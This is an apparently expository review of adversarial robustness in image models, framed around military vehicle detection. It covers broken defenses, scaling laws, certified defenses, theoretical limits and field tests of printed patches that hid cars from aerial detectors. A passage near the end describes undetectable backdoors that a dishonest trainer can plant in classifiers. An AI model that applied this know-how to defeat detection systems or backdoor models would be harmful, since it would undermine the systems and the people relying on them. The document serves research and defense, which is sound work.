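*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones, reports that the ranking has no model newer than 2024. It lists a different CIFAR-10 leader, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under plain AutoAttack. That model is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added component called MeanSparse, which flattens small variations in the network's internal signals. When attackers replaced MeanSparse's gradient with a usable approximation, the same technique that broke several defenses in 2018,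 robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without MeanSparse.

Two other MeanSparse models had similar results. One fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% for the network without MeanSparse. The other, on a version of the test with 100 classes, fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the 42.66% for the network without it.

AutoAttack can therefore overestimate robustness, sometimes by more than this. It measured 18.5% robust accuracy for a version of the defense that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, but more effort with two of its own component attacks lowered that to 7.4%. Another model's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers computed adversarial examples on the network it was based on and transferred them.

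Researchers are still proposing components of this kind. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of about five points on a small adversarially trained network. Given what happened to MeanSparse, it would be wise not to rely on this gain until other researchers have tried to break the component.

The best known robust accuracy on 100 classes is only 42.66%, with 75.22% accuracy on clean pictures. This is worrying for anyone who wants to tell many types of vehicle apart.

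On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, researchers use a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255. The leading model Bunzel reports has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy. It also uses MeanSparse, so its true robust accuracy is probably a little lower.

On unattacked images, Bunzel's robust models are less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

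### What more data and computing power buy

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved simply because nobody had trained a large enough model. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Better synthetic pictures change B and E, so the formula can also estimate what perfect synthetic data would achieve.

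Using the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier teams had divided their computing power badly between model size and data, and they matched the previous record with 20% less computation. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their best model used a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extrapolates to nearly a billion times more computation. It also assumes current training methods, and a better method would change the prediction.

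The 90% ceiling is partly a fault of the test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would also get only about 90% of AutoAttack's pictures right. In about one case in ten, the attack had changed a tiny picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a model could get a perfect score only by giving answers that people disagree with.

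Scale has helped more on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a billion weights on more than a billion pictures, whereas earlier work had used at most 200 million weights and about a million pictures. To limit the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with a one-step attack, then trained briefly on full-size pictures with a three-step attack. Their model reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record and well above the best model Bunzel examined. Of the 30 ImageNet models Bunzel examined, 29 had used no extra training data, so there was probably more room for improvement than on CIFAR-10.

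Wang and colleagues' model also did better against attacks it had not trained on, including one that can change a few pixels by a lot, somewhat like a patch. But the total change allowed was only enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white, whereas a 50-by-50-pixel patch covers 2,500.

Larger models may also need less computation to protect, relative to the computation used in their ordinary training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* found that the computation needed to reach the 10% target grew with roughly the 0.6th power of model size. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much, while the computation for its ordinary training rose tenfold. The paper tested this on only one task, spam detection in text, so the result is at most weak evidence about images.

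More training data seems to help much less without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. The attacks required no knowledge of the model and were often plainly visible, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture, so the results aren't comparable with RobustBench's. Ten times more training data cut the attacks' success rate by only about 3 percentage points, while ten times more weights cut it by about 13. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected collections were more robust than others trained on far more data.

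Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three networks on pictures covered with these patterns. The training protected the networks against patterns with new shapes, but not against patterns with new colors. A vehicle detector trained on an enemy's known camouflage patterns might likewise be unprotected when the enemy changes the colors.

### Extra computation on each picture

Defenders can also use computing power while a model looks at a picture. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, resist many text attacks better when they reason for longer. Longer reasoning has helped less against image attacks, and in an earlier test of OpenAI's o1 it cut their success rate only from 46% to 39%.

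McDonald, Lei and colleagues suspected in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025) that reasoning can't help much if the model misperceives the picture. They compared three similar models that answer questions about images. One had no adversarial training. Another had a light version, applied to the part that processes images after ordinary training. The third, from *Double Visual Defense* (2025), had adversarial training both while it learned from web pictures and while it learned to follow instructions.

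The test used 200 pictures that other researchers had attacked using different models, with a limit of 16/255. Each question had 30 possible answers.

| Adversarial training | Attacked pictures, direct answer | Attacked pictures, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning added 9.5 and 11 points to the two adversarially trained models and 6.5 to the other. With only 200 pictures, the difference between those gains could easily be luck. In a second, more convincing experiment, McDonald and colleagues ran PGD with full knowledge of each model and a very large perturbation limit of 64/255, and counted the steps it took to force a chosen wrong answer. Repeating a protective instruction five times in the prompt raised the average from 25 steps to 63 for the extensively trained model, but only from 6 to 7 for the model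 with no adversarial training.

Although Qwen-2.5-VL-72B is a much larger model, its accuracy on questions with 1,000 possible answers fell from 57% on unaltered pictures to 13% on attacked ones, and reasoning raised it only to 18%. These were transfer attacks, made without access to the model's weights. They did far more damage than Tramèr and colleagues' figure of less than half would suggest, although the limit on changes to the pictures was also larger than usual. Newer models may well do better, but the results suggest that extra reasoning adds to adversarial training and can't replace it.

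### Randomized smoothing

All the robust accuracies so far are upper estimates. Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee that no future attack can overturn, and it works with almost any network. The procedure for one picture is:

1. Make many copies and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Return the most common label.
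4. From the counts, compute a cautious low estimate p₁ of how often the winning class comes up, and a cautious high estimate p₂ for the runner-up.
5. Compute the radius within which the label cannot change.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the radius as:

r = (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A probability of 0.5 gives 0, while 0.99 gives 2.33 and 0.01 gives −2.33. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the position of the winning class can fall by at most d/σ, and that of the runner-up can rise by at most d/σ. The label can change only once the two positions meet, so setting them equal and solving for d gives the formula. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, because p₁ and p₂ are estimated from a sample.

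The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with 0 for black and 1 for white. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01:

r = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

A distance of 1.16 is very short. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each, which moves the picture by √3, or about 1.73, already outside the guarantee. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, a distance of 1.16 changes each number by less than one brightness step. Fully changing a 50-by-50-pixel color patch alters 7,500 numbers and can move the picture by √7,500, or about 87.

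More noise would not close the gap. At the same probabilities, a radius of 87 needs a σ of about 37. Black and white are only 1 apart on this scale, so that much noise would make the picture unrecognizable.

Other certified defenses calculate how far every signal in the network could move if each input changed by any amount within its limit. This takes a lot of computing power and is hard to apply to large networks. RobustBench includes one such model for CIFAR-10. At a limit of 8/255, its provable accuracy is 32.24% and its measured accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. These figures are impressively close, but the model classifies only 44.73% of clean pictures correctly.

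### Certificates for patches

A guarantee against patches has to limit the area an attacker may change instead of the amount of change. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal introduced in 2021, does this by covering parts of the picture. The defender first decides on the largest patch to guard against, then chooses a set of masks such that at least one will hide the patch completely wherever it is. The classifier then works as follows:

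1. Classify the picture once with each mask. If every answer is the same, return it.
2. If the answers differ, take each masked picture that disagrees with the majority and add every mask in the set as a second one.
3. If one of these pictures keeps its label under every second mask, return that label.
4. If none does, return the majority label.

The guarantee applies to any picture that the model classifies correctly under every possible pair of masks when no patch is present. If someone then adds a patch, one of the first masks hides it, so at least one answer in step 1 is right and the answers can't all be the same wrong label. A masked picture with a wrong label can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. The picture whose first mask hides the patch gets the right label under every second mask. If the majority label is wrong, step 3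 therefore returns that picture's label, and if the majority label is right, step 4 returns it.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against one square patch covering up to 2% of the picture. Against a patch, this is far more useful than smoothing, because the guarantee holds whatever the attacker paints inside the square.

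The size limit is the main problem for military use. Two percent of a 224 by 224 picture is a square about 32 pixels wide, so even the 50 by 50 patch, which covers 5%, is outside the guarantee. If the defender uses 36 masks in a six-by-six grid, each has to be about 64 pixels wide to be sure of hiding a 32-pixel patch. A vehicle seen from high up may be smaller than that, so a single mask could cover it entirely. The model would then fail the two-mask condition, and there would be no certificate. Larger patches make this worse because they need larger masks. Several patches, or camouflage over a whole vehicle, would also break the assumption of one small patch. Finally, PatchCleanser is a defense for classifiers, and searching a landscape for vehicles requires a detector.

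### Whether a certificate provides security

Cullen and colleagues, who work at the University of Melbourne and Australia's defense research agency, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives the distance from the picture the model received to the nearest picture with a different label. Their main objection is that an adversarial example can have a certificate too, and an operator, unlike a researcher in a laboratory, does not know whether the received picture is clean or what it shows.

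They illustrate this with a useless classifier that gives every picture the same label with 75% probability. Every picture gets a certificate, even though most of the labels are wrong. They add that publishing the certified distances may help attackers, because the distances show where to look for adversarial examples. A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't normally cover a rotated or shifted object. More broadly, they worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections.

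Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that partial protection is still an improvement, but think the false confidence is likely to matter more. A better reply starts from certified accuracy, the share of labeled test pictures that a model both classifies correctly and certifies. The useless classifier would do badly on this measure. Unlike an AutoAttack score, a good model's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy against any attack within the limit, provided that the pictures in use resemble the test pictures.

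The certificate on a received picture is also more useful than the main objection suggests, because it applies even if an attacker has already altered the picture. If the certified radius is 1.16 and the attacker changed the picture by less than that, the model would have given the clean original the same label. The label may still be wrong, but only if the model would have mislabelled the original too. If the attack did change the label, the received picture must be at least its own certified radius away from the original.

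The disagreement thus depends mostly on whether the attacker stays within the limit. Someone who slightly alters a digital image to avoid notice might stay within it, but someone who paints a truck has no reason to. For that second attacker, Cullen and colleagues seem right about today's certificates. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal that an operator can act on. A perception system could send pictures that lack a certificate to a person, who would then have more pictures to review.

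## Mathematical arguments that the attacker has the advantage

Theorists have proposed several reasons why attackers keep beating defenses. Some results prove that robustness is hard to achieve, and others prove that it is impossible for artificial data. None rules out a model that resists small changes to real photographs, and very few apply to a vehicle painted to fool a model.

### The order of moves

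Normally a defender trains a model and puts it to use, and an attacker then looks for whatever does it the most harm. This is a game in which the score is the model's error rate. The defender picks a classifier f to keep the score low, and the attacker picks an attack a to push it up:

min over f of [ max over a of error(f, a) ] ≥ max over a of [ min over f of error(f, a) ]

In a zero-sum game where both sides play optimally, the defender loses at least as much when it commits first as when the attacker does, so it never hurts to go second.

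Suppose the defender has two models, and the attacker can paint a truck in two ways.

| | Stripes | Spots |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Misses the truck | Finds the truck |
| Model B | Finds the truck | Misses the truck |

Suppose the defender has two models, and stripes hide a truck from model A but not model B, while another pattern hides it only from model B. If the defender commits to model A first, the attacker paints stripes and the model always misses the truck. If the attacker has to paint first, the defender picks the model that the pattern doesn't fool and always finds the truck. The defender can also choose a model by tossing a coin for each picture. Even if the attacker knows about the coin, they can't predict how it will land, so either pattern hides the truck only half the time.

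*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves more generally that no fixed classifier is safe against every attack, and that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues prove that the two sides of the inequality become equal once both players may randomize, so the order of moves no longer matters.

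The defender can still do badly when neither side has an advantage. If a zigzag pattern fools both models, choosing between them by coin flip doesn't help. The random resizing defense of 2018 failed for this reason. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so the models in a mixture probably share many weaknesses.

How much the coin flip helps also depends on the attacker's goal. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker who needs only one error has a 97% chance of getting it within five attempts. Someone hiding a truck needs the model to fail on every look, and the chance of that over five looks is 3%. An attacker who uses paint also often has to commit first, because repainting a fleet takes longer than updating a model.

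### One weak point

An attacker also needs only one weak point, while a defender has to cover them all. This argument is separate from the one about the order of moves, because it would hold even if both sides moved at the same time. Cullen and colleagues apply it to defenses without guarantees, which they describe as responses to particular attacks. They say these defenses fail once someone finds an undefended route.

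The attacker has an advantage because a defense must withstand every change the attacker could make to a picture, and the attacker needs only one that works. Certified defenses remove this advantage for attacks within their certified limit, but not for attacks outside it. Robust accuracy also accounts for it within one threat model, since a picture counts as a failure if any one change succeeds.

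The argument assumes that an attacker needs to succeed only once, which is true of someone breaking into a computer network. But someone hiding a truck has to succeed every time a sensor looks, so the burden of covering every case falls at least partly on the attacker.

### Errors close to almost every input

In a space with very many dimensions, nearly all the data lies close to any region that holds even a small share of it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If the region is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, almost every input has an error nearby. This argument doesn't depend on whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

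The clearest case is Gaussian data, in which each number varies independently along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A classical theorem, which Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied to image models in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, then limits how far away the errors can be:

median distance to the nearest error ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

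Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from the randomized smoothing formula. For a 1% error rate it gives −2.33, so half of all inputs lie within 2.33 standard deviations of an error.

The proof uses the fact that, among all regions of a given probability, one with a flat edge is farthest from typical inputs. The distance to a flat edge depends on only one direction, so a flat-edged region that holds 1% of the data starts 2.33σ from the center, the point beyond which 1% of a bell curve lies. Half of all inputs are on the region's side of the center, so they are at most 2.33σ from it. An error region of any other shape with the same probability is at least as close to typical inputs.

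The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions n, but the length of a typical input is σ√n. In three dimensions that length is 1.73σ, so the nearest error can be further away than the input is long. With 150,528 numbers per picture, the length is about 388σ, and a distance of 2.33σ is 0.6% of it.

Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the errors very slowly. At one error in a million, the distance is 4.75σ (1.2% of the typical length), about twice the distance at a 1% error rate. Increasing the distance to ten times that at 1% would require an error rate of about one in 10¹²⁰.

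Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A network had to decide which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

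Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit for the spheres task that is much like the Gaussian one. Networks of three very different designs all came close to it, so a network can become much more robust on this task only by making fewer errors.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, went further and dropped the assumption that the classifier makes errors at all. They treated pictures as points in a cube, with each number between 0 and 1. Take any class to which the classifier gives at most half of the cube. With a small correction that later researchers made to the formula, the chance that a picture from that class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within distance ε, is at least:

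1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how tightly the class is packed, and is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube. For such a class, the formula gives 99.3% at a distance of 1, regardless of how the classifier is trained. That distance is less than it takes to turn a single pixel from black to white.

### Whether real pictures behave this way

Classes of real photographs are packed so tightly in the cube that the guarantee disappears. Images from a class spread evenly over the cube would look like static.

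Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured the packing for vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures by estimating the volume of a box around each class at several resolutions. At 96 by 96 pixels, an average class of seeds fills about one part in 10³⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the cube. With U that large, the formula gives a positive number only at distances above about 160, and no two pictures of that size can be more than about 166 apart.

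The estimate is rough because most of the pictures were made by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals. But it would have to be wrong by an enormous amount for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee's failure doesn't prove that robust classifiers exist for these pictures, because the classes would also have to be far enough apart.

The formula is also uninformative under the usual limits on how much each pixel can change. At a limit of 8/255, it gives a meaningless probability of about −4, even for an evenly spread class. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, though a tighter version of the formula may work for classes that take up very little of the cube.

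In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, attacks still got easier as resolution rose. To fool an adversarially trained network on 90% of the seed pictures it normally got right, an attacker needed a typical change of 6.6 brightness steps at 64 by 64 pixels, but only 1.2 at 400 by 400. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

Shafahi and colleagues found evidence that having more pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. They enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible classifier tolerates the same typical change per pixel at every size. Ordinarily trained networks were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so the training must have caused the added vulnerability. Even after adversarial training, small color photographs were far more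 vulnerable than enlarged digits with almost the same number of values, so complexity seems to make images harder to protect than size does.

Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap between theory and practice. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of handwritten digits, and the average digit was 6.59 away from it. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3. A classifier could therefore be about five times as robust at the same error rate without violating any theorem. Measuring the length of the input also solves the two-sphere task easily and robustly.

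Ford and colleagues applied the Gaussian theorem to real pictures by adding Gaussian noise to a photograph many times. The noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution whatever the photograph shows, so if a model gets 1% of them wrong, at least half of the copies must lie within 2.33σ of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

The theorem proves nothing about clean photographs, but the networks tested behaved much as it would suggest. One network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The copies were at a distance of about 31 from the original, and an attack found an image it classified as a poodle at a distance of 0.189, over 160 times closer. This also helps explain why training on noise gives so little protection, since even a tiny error rate in noise implies errors very close by.

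*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) gives the defender some hope. On an artificial visual task, restricting the attacker to pictures that the task could produce cut the number of adversarial errors by 90%, and those that remained looked like ordinary mistakes on hard cases. A camera records only scenes that exist, so many laboratory examples may never reach one, although an attacker can still change the scene itself, for example by painting a truck in a strange pattern.

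I expect concentration of measure to play some part in practice, but it can't by itself show that robustness is impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies related geometry to image networks, but only to untrained ones with random weights.

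### Robust models that are hard to find

A robust classifier might exist but be impractical to find. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why attackers could fool every known classifier: no robust one exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argued that data is probably not the obstacle. Under standard assumptions, if a robust classifier exists, a fairly small number of examples is enough to identify it, though the search may take exponentially long.

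"Adversarial examples from computational constraints" uses a constructed task to show that computation could be the obstacle to learning a robust classifier. The task has two classes that differ robustly only along a few hidden directions. Along those directions the classes are far apart, but they match a bell curve in their averages, spreads and many other statistics. A simple linear model can learn to separate the classes, though not robustly. Any method that learns only from averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs exponentially many averages to find a robust classifier.

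The proof establishes, in a toy case, that robust learning can be far harder than ordinary learning. It doesn't cover every possible algorithm, and nobody has shown that robust features in photographs are hidden in this way. Computational hardness can also hinder the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a problem in which adversarial examples exist but an attacker with limited computing power rarely finds them.

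On other data, the extra difficulty of learning a robust classifier almost disappears. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, studied Gaussian data and classifiers for which few inputs lie near the boundary between classes. Their algorithm finds a classifier nearly as accurate as the best of these and about as robust. For small attack distances, it takes roughly as long as the best known method for ordinary learning, which gives no robustness.

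A robust learning algorithm that takes roughly as long as an ordinary one is still far too slow for pictures. The running time is about d raised to the power K²/ε², where d is the number of input values, K describes how many inputs lie near the boundary and ε is the extra error allowed. With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and 150,528 values, this is about 10⁵¹⁸ steps, ignoring constants. The result is valuable because it disproves the supposed law that robust learning is always much harder than ordinary learning.

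Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, give reason to doubt another supposed law, that robustness and accuracy are incompatible. They prove that if a model is flexible enough, making it robust to changes of size ε moves its boundary between two classes by at most an amount proportional to √ε, or to ε in smoother cases. Some of the accuracy that robust models lose in practice may therefore be due to the models and their training.

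### How large a robust model must be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, put a price on robustness in weights. They measure a model's sensitivity by the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. For a model that fits noisy training data closely:

sensitivity ≥ constant × √(n · d / p)

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of values in each, and p the number of weights. Fitting the examples at all takes about n weights, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d. Quadrupling the number of weights at best halves the sensitivity.

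Real pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced the pixel count d with a smaller "effective" number. For handwritten digits, they estimated that a robust network needs 1 million to 10 million weights. Networks in Mądry and colleagues' experiments became robust somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 billion to 100 billion, which they call "highly speculative". The billion-weight model that set the ImageNet record in 2024 is well short of that, and it also trained on far more pictures, which raises the requirement further.

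The proof assumes isoperimetry, the same spreading-out of data that the concentration arguments rely on. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) questions whether real data meets that condition and derives a different limit without it. It also stresses that a large model is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The original law concerns models that predict numbers, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that classifiers need extra weights too. The law may not apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise.

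Armies with large budgets could perhaps afford models that resist small changes to images. These arguments don't establish how many weights a model would need to resist attacks that use paint.

### Refusing to answer

A defender who can't classify an attacked picture correctly might at least reject it. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ten detectors showed how badly this can go, and Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that there is a general reason. Anyone with a detector that works against changes up to a distance ε can build a classifier that works up to ε/2:

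1. Run the detector on the received picture. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 for a picture that it accepts, and return that picture's label.

If the attacker changed a clean picture by at most ε/2, the clean picture is inside the search area, so the search finds something. Everything in the search area is within ε of the clean picture, where the detector either rejects or gives the right label, so any label the search returns must be right.

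The search would take far too long for a real network, so the recipe is mainly useful for checking whether a claimed result is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any in existence. One detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known figure was 30%. Another was reported to work on handwritten digits at a limit larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of a different class, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another.

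A slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr replied in effect that nobody then knew how to use more computation to make classifiers more robust, and that robustness seemed to be limited by training data instead. Later results on models that reason for longer weaken this reply a little.

Rejection can double the distance at which a defense works. In practice, a classifier had 39% certified accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. But an attacker can still cause pictures to be rejected, which leaves more for people to review.

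Tramèr's proof doesn't cover patches. It requires a measure of distance in which the distance between two images is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Patches don't satisfy this condition, because a picture with a patch on the left and the same picture with a patch on the right differ in two places, which no single small patch can produce. Detecting a patch may therefore be much easier than classifying the image correctly despite it.

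### Cryptographic results

The strongest impossibility result concerns attacks by the model's supplier. Lange and colleagues describe a 2022 proof by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier and later control its output with tiny changes to the input. Cryptography hides the backdoor, so the buyer can't detect it. A 2025 follow-up showed how to neutralize such backdoors without finding them, by combining the model's answers to several related inputs. The examples it covers include linear functions and simple polynomials, which are much simpler than image networks.

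Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that for every learnable classification task, either a single attack fools every defender whose computing budget is below roughly the square root of the attacker's, or a single defense withstands every attacker whose budget is below roughly the square root of the defender's, or both. For example, if the stronger side can run 10²⁰ steps, the result applies to opponents limited to about 10¹⁰.

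This theorem lets the attacker send any inputs that the defender can't statistically distinguish from ordinary ones, with no limit on how much a picture may change. That is closer to camouflage than a limit of 8/255 is, but an army has to hide the trucks it has and can't choose its inputs freely. The theorem also doesn't establish which of the two cases applies to recognizing vehicles. The tasks with a provably unstoppable attack are built around encryption. An earlier paper in this line, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), showed that tasks solvable by a sufficiently limited class of models always have a defense, even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

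Gluch and colleagues constructed tasks in which each input has many valid answers. On these tasks, a defender that does extra computation after seeing the input withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model trained on the same budget. The tasks are artificial and do not involve classification, but the result proves that a defender can gain by doing some of its computation after the attacker has moved.

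### Human vision

People easily recognize objects in most adversarial images. Bubeck and colleagues take this as evidence that robust classifiers exist for natural images. Tramèr adds that some efficient natural process must be able to produce robustness to small changes, since the brain has it. This is probably the best reply to any claim that the geometry of images, or the difficulty of learning, makes such robustness impossible.

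Human vision is limited evidence that perception can be made robust. Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so people have mostly faced attacks designed for machines, and we don't know how well they would withstand a white-box attack on their own vision. Human vision also shows that a solution exists without showing how to train one.

Human vision is even weaker evidence that a robust solution exists for military perception, because camouflage fools people. A person who ignores faint pixel changes can easily miss a tank under a net.

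### Impossibility, cost and toy cases

Most of these theorems concern the distance between a clean picture and an attacked one. A misclassified picture close to the clean one is no use to someone painting a truck if no paint can produce it from every angle an aircraft might see. Paint can also change a picture much more than the usual limits on perturbation size allow. Concentration of measure therefore can't prove that a given paint job will work, and a classifier unaffected by concentration could still be fooled by paint.

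Large changes can also make reliable recognition impossible, and showing this takes no advanced mathematics. If a covered truck and a covered haystack produce identical pictures, no model or person can use those pictures to tell them apart. More training can't help, but another kind of sensor might.

| Argument | What it establishes | Real photographs | Painted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving second | A cost of using a fixed model, which randomizing can reduce | Applies | Applies, but the painter often moves first |
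| Concentration of measure | Impossibility for evenly spread data, which is a toy case | Applies only to noisy copies | Doesn't apply |
| Tasks that are hard to learn robustly | A toy case | Unknown | Doesn't apply |
| Model size | A cost | Probably applies in some form | Doesn't apply |
| Detection compared with classification | A cost: rejecting pictures at most doubles the distance | Applies to small changes | Doesn't cover patches |
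| An attack or a defense for every task | Neither, because the winner remains open | Applies | Applies only loosely |
| Undetectable backdoors | Impossibility of detection, under cryptographic assumptions | Applies if the supplier is dishonest | Depends on whether the trigger survives the camera |

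## Physical tests against aerial cameras and radar

In published field tests, printed patterns have hidden vehicles from cameras up to about 60 meters away, sometimes from detectors the attacker had no access to. The patterns usually work less well as the camera moves back or to one side. Military aircraft often watch from kilometers away, and claims about patterns at that range are extrapolations.

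### RAND's Jeep

RAND's 2022 study is an early test, and its three detectors are now old. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote desert site while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 meters). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep in some runs and laid them along its route in others. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, so the test was close to the best case for an attacker.

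The three detectors had the same design. Two were trained on satellite pictures of towns, and the third on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. None had a "Jeep" category, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. Without patches, all three still located it in most frames.

The patches cut detection rates to nearly zero in a digital test, but they had much less effect when printed. At about 100 feet, the printed patches made the models detect the Jeep as two objects. They stopped working at higher altitudes because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly.

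This comparison exaggerates how much printing weakened the patches. For the digital test, Zhang and colleagues had pasted patches into the image datasets used to train the detectors, whereas the printed test involved a new vehicle and a new landscape as well as a real camera. But even the low-altitude success was modest, because reporting one Jeep as two objects would hardly hide it from a person checking the detections.

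### Roof patches at 40 and 60 meters

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported much stronger effects from greater heights. The researchers printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on coated paper and put them on the roofs of three cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 meters up, and a car park from a drone at 60 meters.

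Their detector gives each box an objectness score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the box contains an object. The table shows the average score with a patch divided by the average score without one, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Height | Car | Parked in sun | Parked in shade | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Gray | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 |
| 40 m | White | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 |
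| 60 m | Gray | 0.509 | – | – |
| 60 m | White | 0.746 | – | – |
| 60 m | Blue | – | 0.208 | – |

Suppose a car scores 0.9 without a patch and the detector reports anything above 0.5. A ratio of 0.3 lowers the score to 0.27, so the detector misses the car, while a ratio of 0.746 lowers it only to 0.67, so the detector still finds it. The patches therefore worked well at 40 meters and unevenly at 60.

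*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) presents the same physical results. Its table cites Du and colleagues and matches the earlier numbers, and the video frame totals are also identical, so the two papers report a single field test.

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, an optimized roof patch cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%. Covering the roof apparently caused most of the drop. In their flights, Du and colleagues compared patched cars only with bare ones, so nobody can tell how much of the physical effect came from the optimized pattern.

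Du and colleagues also tried three long strips laid on the ground around a car, which would let a driver park inside the pattern. In digital tests on the side street, the strips lowered scores by 81%, compared with 71% for the roof patch. In the real street they were weaker than the patch, with ratios of 0.429 and 0.748. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes of view disrupt the alignment between car and strips, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

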